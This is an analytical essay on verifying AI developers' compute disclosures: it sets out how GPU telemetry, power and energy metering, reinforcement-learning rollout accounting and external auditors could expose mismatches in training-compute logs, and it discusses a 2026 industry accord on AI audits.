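Low utilisation is not in itself a sign of cheating. The B300 run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* averaged 18% once slow restarts were included. By contrast, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering training data, reports that training on 128 H100s reached 56% of their theoretical peak, or 70% of the speed that H100s can reach in practice. A log therefore has to include the peak used and the number format, since an H100's peak in the 8-bit format is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the BF16 figure.

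Even a perfect record of Llama 3.1 405B's training would not cover all the compute in Meta's cluster. The cluster had about 24,600 GPUs, and the run used at most 16,384 of them. With that many GPUs, the run's 30.84 million GPU-hours would take about 78 days. The other 8,192 GPUs could supply 15.4 million GPU-hours in that time, enough for 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% of peak, which is above the EU threshold. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to log all their compute, not only what they use for declared models.

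### Mismatches that telemetry could expose

An auditor who only checks a company's job records against its published totals may miss an error that appears in both. Telemetry adds readings from the chips themselves. The table gives examples of conflicts between these readings and the company's records.

| The log entry | A reading that does not fit | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chips were idle | Close to full power all night | Stress tests on new hardware |
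| Chips were serving customers | The regular cycle of training steps | Permitted fine-tuning, or a false alarm |
| Training ran at 40% utilisation | Low power and little traffic between chips | A faulty counter |
| A failure stopped the run at 14:00 | No fall in power at that time | A clock set to the wrong time zone |
| The job used 10,000 chips | The same activity on 12,000 chips | A second job recorded elsewhere |

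Idle time should be the easiest category to check, because a working chip draws much more power than an idle one. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle, which would be 7,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. The NVML classifier could help check whether chips the company lists as serving customers are actually training, though its false-alarm rate on busy public chatbots is unknown.

Large runs also leave a record of when they stop and start. According to a passage of Meta's paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, tens of thousands of GPUs may pause at once while they save a checkpoint or wait for data, which can instantly change the data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. One failure every three hours for 54 days adds up to more than 400 interruptions, and an auditor could take their times from the job log and look for matching drops in the power record. A log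 with the wrong dates, or for a different cluster, would fail this test quickly. A match would confirm when the chips were working together, but would provide no information about the training data.

Some honest mismatches come from differences in what is counted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts only the arithmetic the model strictly needs and leaves out recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to save memory. Those repeated calculations still use electricity, so judging by power use, the chips would look busier than their reported utilisation suggests.

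Checks like these can also catch simple errors. Meta's table of interruptions lists 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total and 72 memory failures as 17.2%. If the memory figure is right, there were about 419 interruptions, and the faulty GPUs made up 35% of them. Data Center Dynamics repeated the 30.1% figure. The mistake is harmless, but an auditor should expect many like it in a log with thousands of entries.

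### Energy as a second check

An auditor can check reported chip-hours against energy use if the energy was measured. The power figure on Meta's model card, 700 watts for each GPU, is the chip's maximum rating rather than a measurement. Multiplying it by the reported 30.84 million GPU-hours gives 21.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh), but an auditor cannot use this total to check the hours because it is calculated from them.

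The card's emissions figures have the same weakness. Meta reports 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for the largest model, based on the local electricity supply. For all three models, emissions are about 0.29 kilograms per GPU-hour, so Meta seems to have calculated them from the hours as well. A user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face asked how Meta had calculated the emissions, because the paper linked from a related card appeared to be about Google (*What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*).

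A meter on the chips' power supply would measure energy use separately from the company's declared hours. Suppose a company used 30.84 million H100-hours at an average of 600 watts, so the meter recorded 18.5 GWh. If the company declared only 20 million hours, the declared work could account for at most 14 GWh, with every chip at its maximum rating of 700 watts. The auditor would know that at least 4.5 GWh had gone to something else.

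The test is less useful when the reading is below the maximum, which could mean either that the company overstated its hours or that the chips spent time waiting for data. A meter for the whole building would also include servers, network equipment and cooling. Sastry and colleagues' example of a cluster implies 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the servers for 30.84 million H100-hours would use about 39 GWh before cooling. The auditor would have to measure this overhead at each site, and could still check only chip-hours, not FLOP, because the energy needed for each operation varies so much.

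### When training is mostly inference

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, called rollouts. This is ordinary inference, but its only purpose is to train the model, so an auditor who correctly identifies a chip's activity as inference may wrongly conclude that the chip isn't being used for training.

A model can generate new rollouts while the training system updates parameters using earlier ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that training speed then depends partly on how quickly finished rollouts arrive.

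A rough calculation shows how much of the work can be inference. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on one takes about 6. If the model generates k tokens for every token it trains on, then:

Share of FLOP spent on generation = 2k ÷ (2k + 6) = k ÷ (k + 3)

If the training system uses every generated token once, generation takes 25% of the compute. If it uses one token in ten, generation takes 77%. Generation may take an even larger share of the chip-hours, because producing text one token at a time often makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic circuits. If generation ran at a third of the training system's utilisation, it would take half the chip-hours in the first case and 91% in the second.

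A classifier could therefore correctly label nine-tenths of the chips in a large training project as doing inference. Those labels are useful if a rule limits only the compute used to update a model's parameters. But the EU threshold, on a plain reading, also includes the compute used to generate attempts, so an auditor would have to add those chips' compute back to the total.

Dean and Larsen record rollouts as internal inference, then count them as capabilities work if they help train a better model. That seems right, but it relies on the company to state what the rollouts were for.

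Network records might provide some independent evidence. Chips that generate rollouts need updated weights as training progresses. A full set of weights for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If chips that supposedly served customers received a new set every few minutes, an auditor would have good reason to ask why. A single transfer would be weak evidence of training, because companies also load weights when they release a model or add chips.

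### The purpose of the work

Power readings can't show why a company ran a job. Two fine-tuning runs may use the same model, chips and amount of energy, even though one produces a filter for dangerous requests and the other a better coding assistant. Dean and Larsen would count the first as non-capabilities work and the second as capabilities work. To tell them apart, an auditor has to inspect the code and data, track how the company uses the finished model, and talk to the people involved.

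The 2% of compute in the example that served customers and also contributed to training is even harder to check. The chips do the same work whether or not the company keeps the output, and the company might decide to train on the conversations months later. The auditor would then have to trace the contents of a new training set back to old customer records.

Better hardware would solve only part of this problem. A secure processor attached to each AI chip, as in the flexHEG design, could compare the chip's memory with the declared workload. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That estimate now looks optimistic. A working version could confirm that a chip was running the declared code, but someone would still have to judge whether that code counted as capabilities research.

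Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. They think the exact wording matters little if companies cannot use their non-capabilities compute in ways that greatly improve their models. This view is reasonable for following one company over time, as long as its definition stays the same. It is less convincing for comparing companies, because two companies doing identical work could publish quite different splits between capabilities and non-capabilities compute. Under the broad definition, safety research that happens to make a model more capable would count against any limit, which gives companies a reason to do less of it.

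### Open telemetry from public clusters

Auditors will also need examples of what ordinary work looks like on a large cluster. Outside researchers can label their own test jobs accurately but rarely have more than a few chips, and the leading AI companies are unlikely to publish labelled readings from their huge clusters.

A proposal from September 2026 suggests filling this gap with data from publicly funded clusters. Their operators would publish GPU telemetry together with a description of each job, and anyone could use the data to build and test classifiers and compare types of hardware. The proposal recommends starting in Switzerland, where a public project is training an open language model called Apertus on Alps, a cluster with more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips. Network taps and external sensors could come later.

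The model for this is Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, there was no independent public source on what the satellites were doing, so volunteers built one within roughly two months. They could because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone and the EU publishes the format. GPU readings, by contrast, stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them.

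According to the proposal itself, voluntary participation would mostly reveal the activity of operators nobody is worried about, a company might join to avoid stricter checks, and operators can falsify the readings. These are serious problems for enforcing a treaty, but they matter much less for research. A public archive could supply data the NVML study lacked, on training across many servers and on long periods of real use. Public clusters that also run scientific work would help measure false alarms, but they would help less with commercial chatbots, whose traffic comes from far more users.

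### Who would do the auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that third parties verify AI companies' claims about safety and security, and compare their practices with agreed standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". An auditor of compute logs would need the same kind of access, since the entries could reveal a company's research plans, customers and training data.

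The largest American developers have promised to hire outside auditors, though for a different purpose. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, commits each company to controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports.

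The White House announced dates after a meeting with the companies on 3 December, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

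None of the four points mentions compute. The auditors will assess whether a company can detect problems such as a model breaking into computer systems, but the accord does not require them to find out how much of the company's compute goes into research. A company could extend its contract with the auditor to cover a compute disclosure. This might be the quickest way to try Dean and Larsen's scheme, because the auditor would already have staff and some access inside the company.

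Critics of the accord doubt that such arrangements are strong enough. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argues for legal liability and regulation instead. The same concern applies to compute audits, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor may be able to replace one that asks difficult questions, unless a regulator has a say in the appointment.

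The contract would also have to specify which records the auditor can see. An auditor with only the job log could check its arithmetic and question staff. To test whether the log was complete, the auditor would also need a chip count, the original telemetry files and, ideally, readings from a meter the company did not control.
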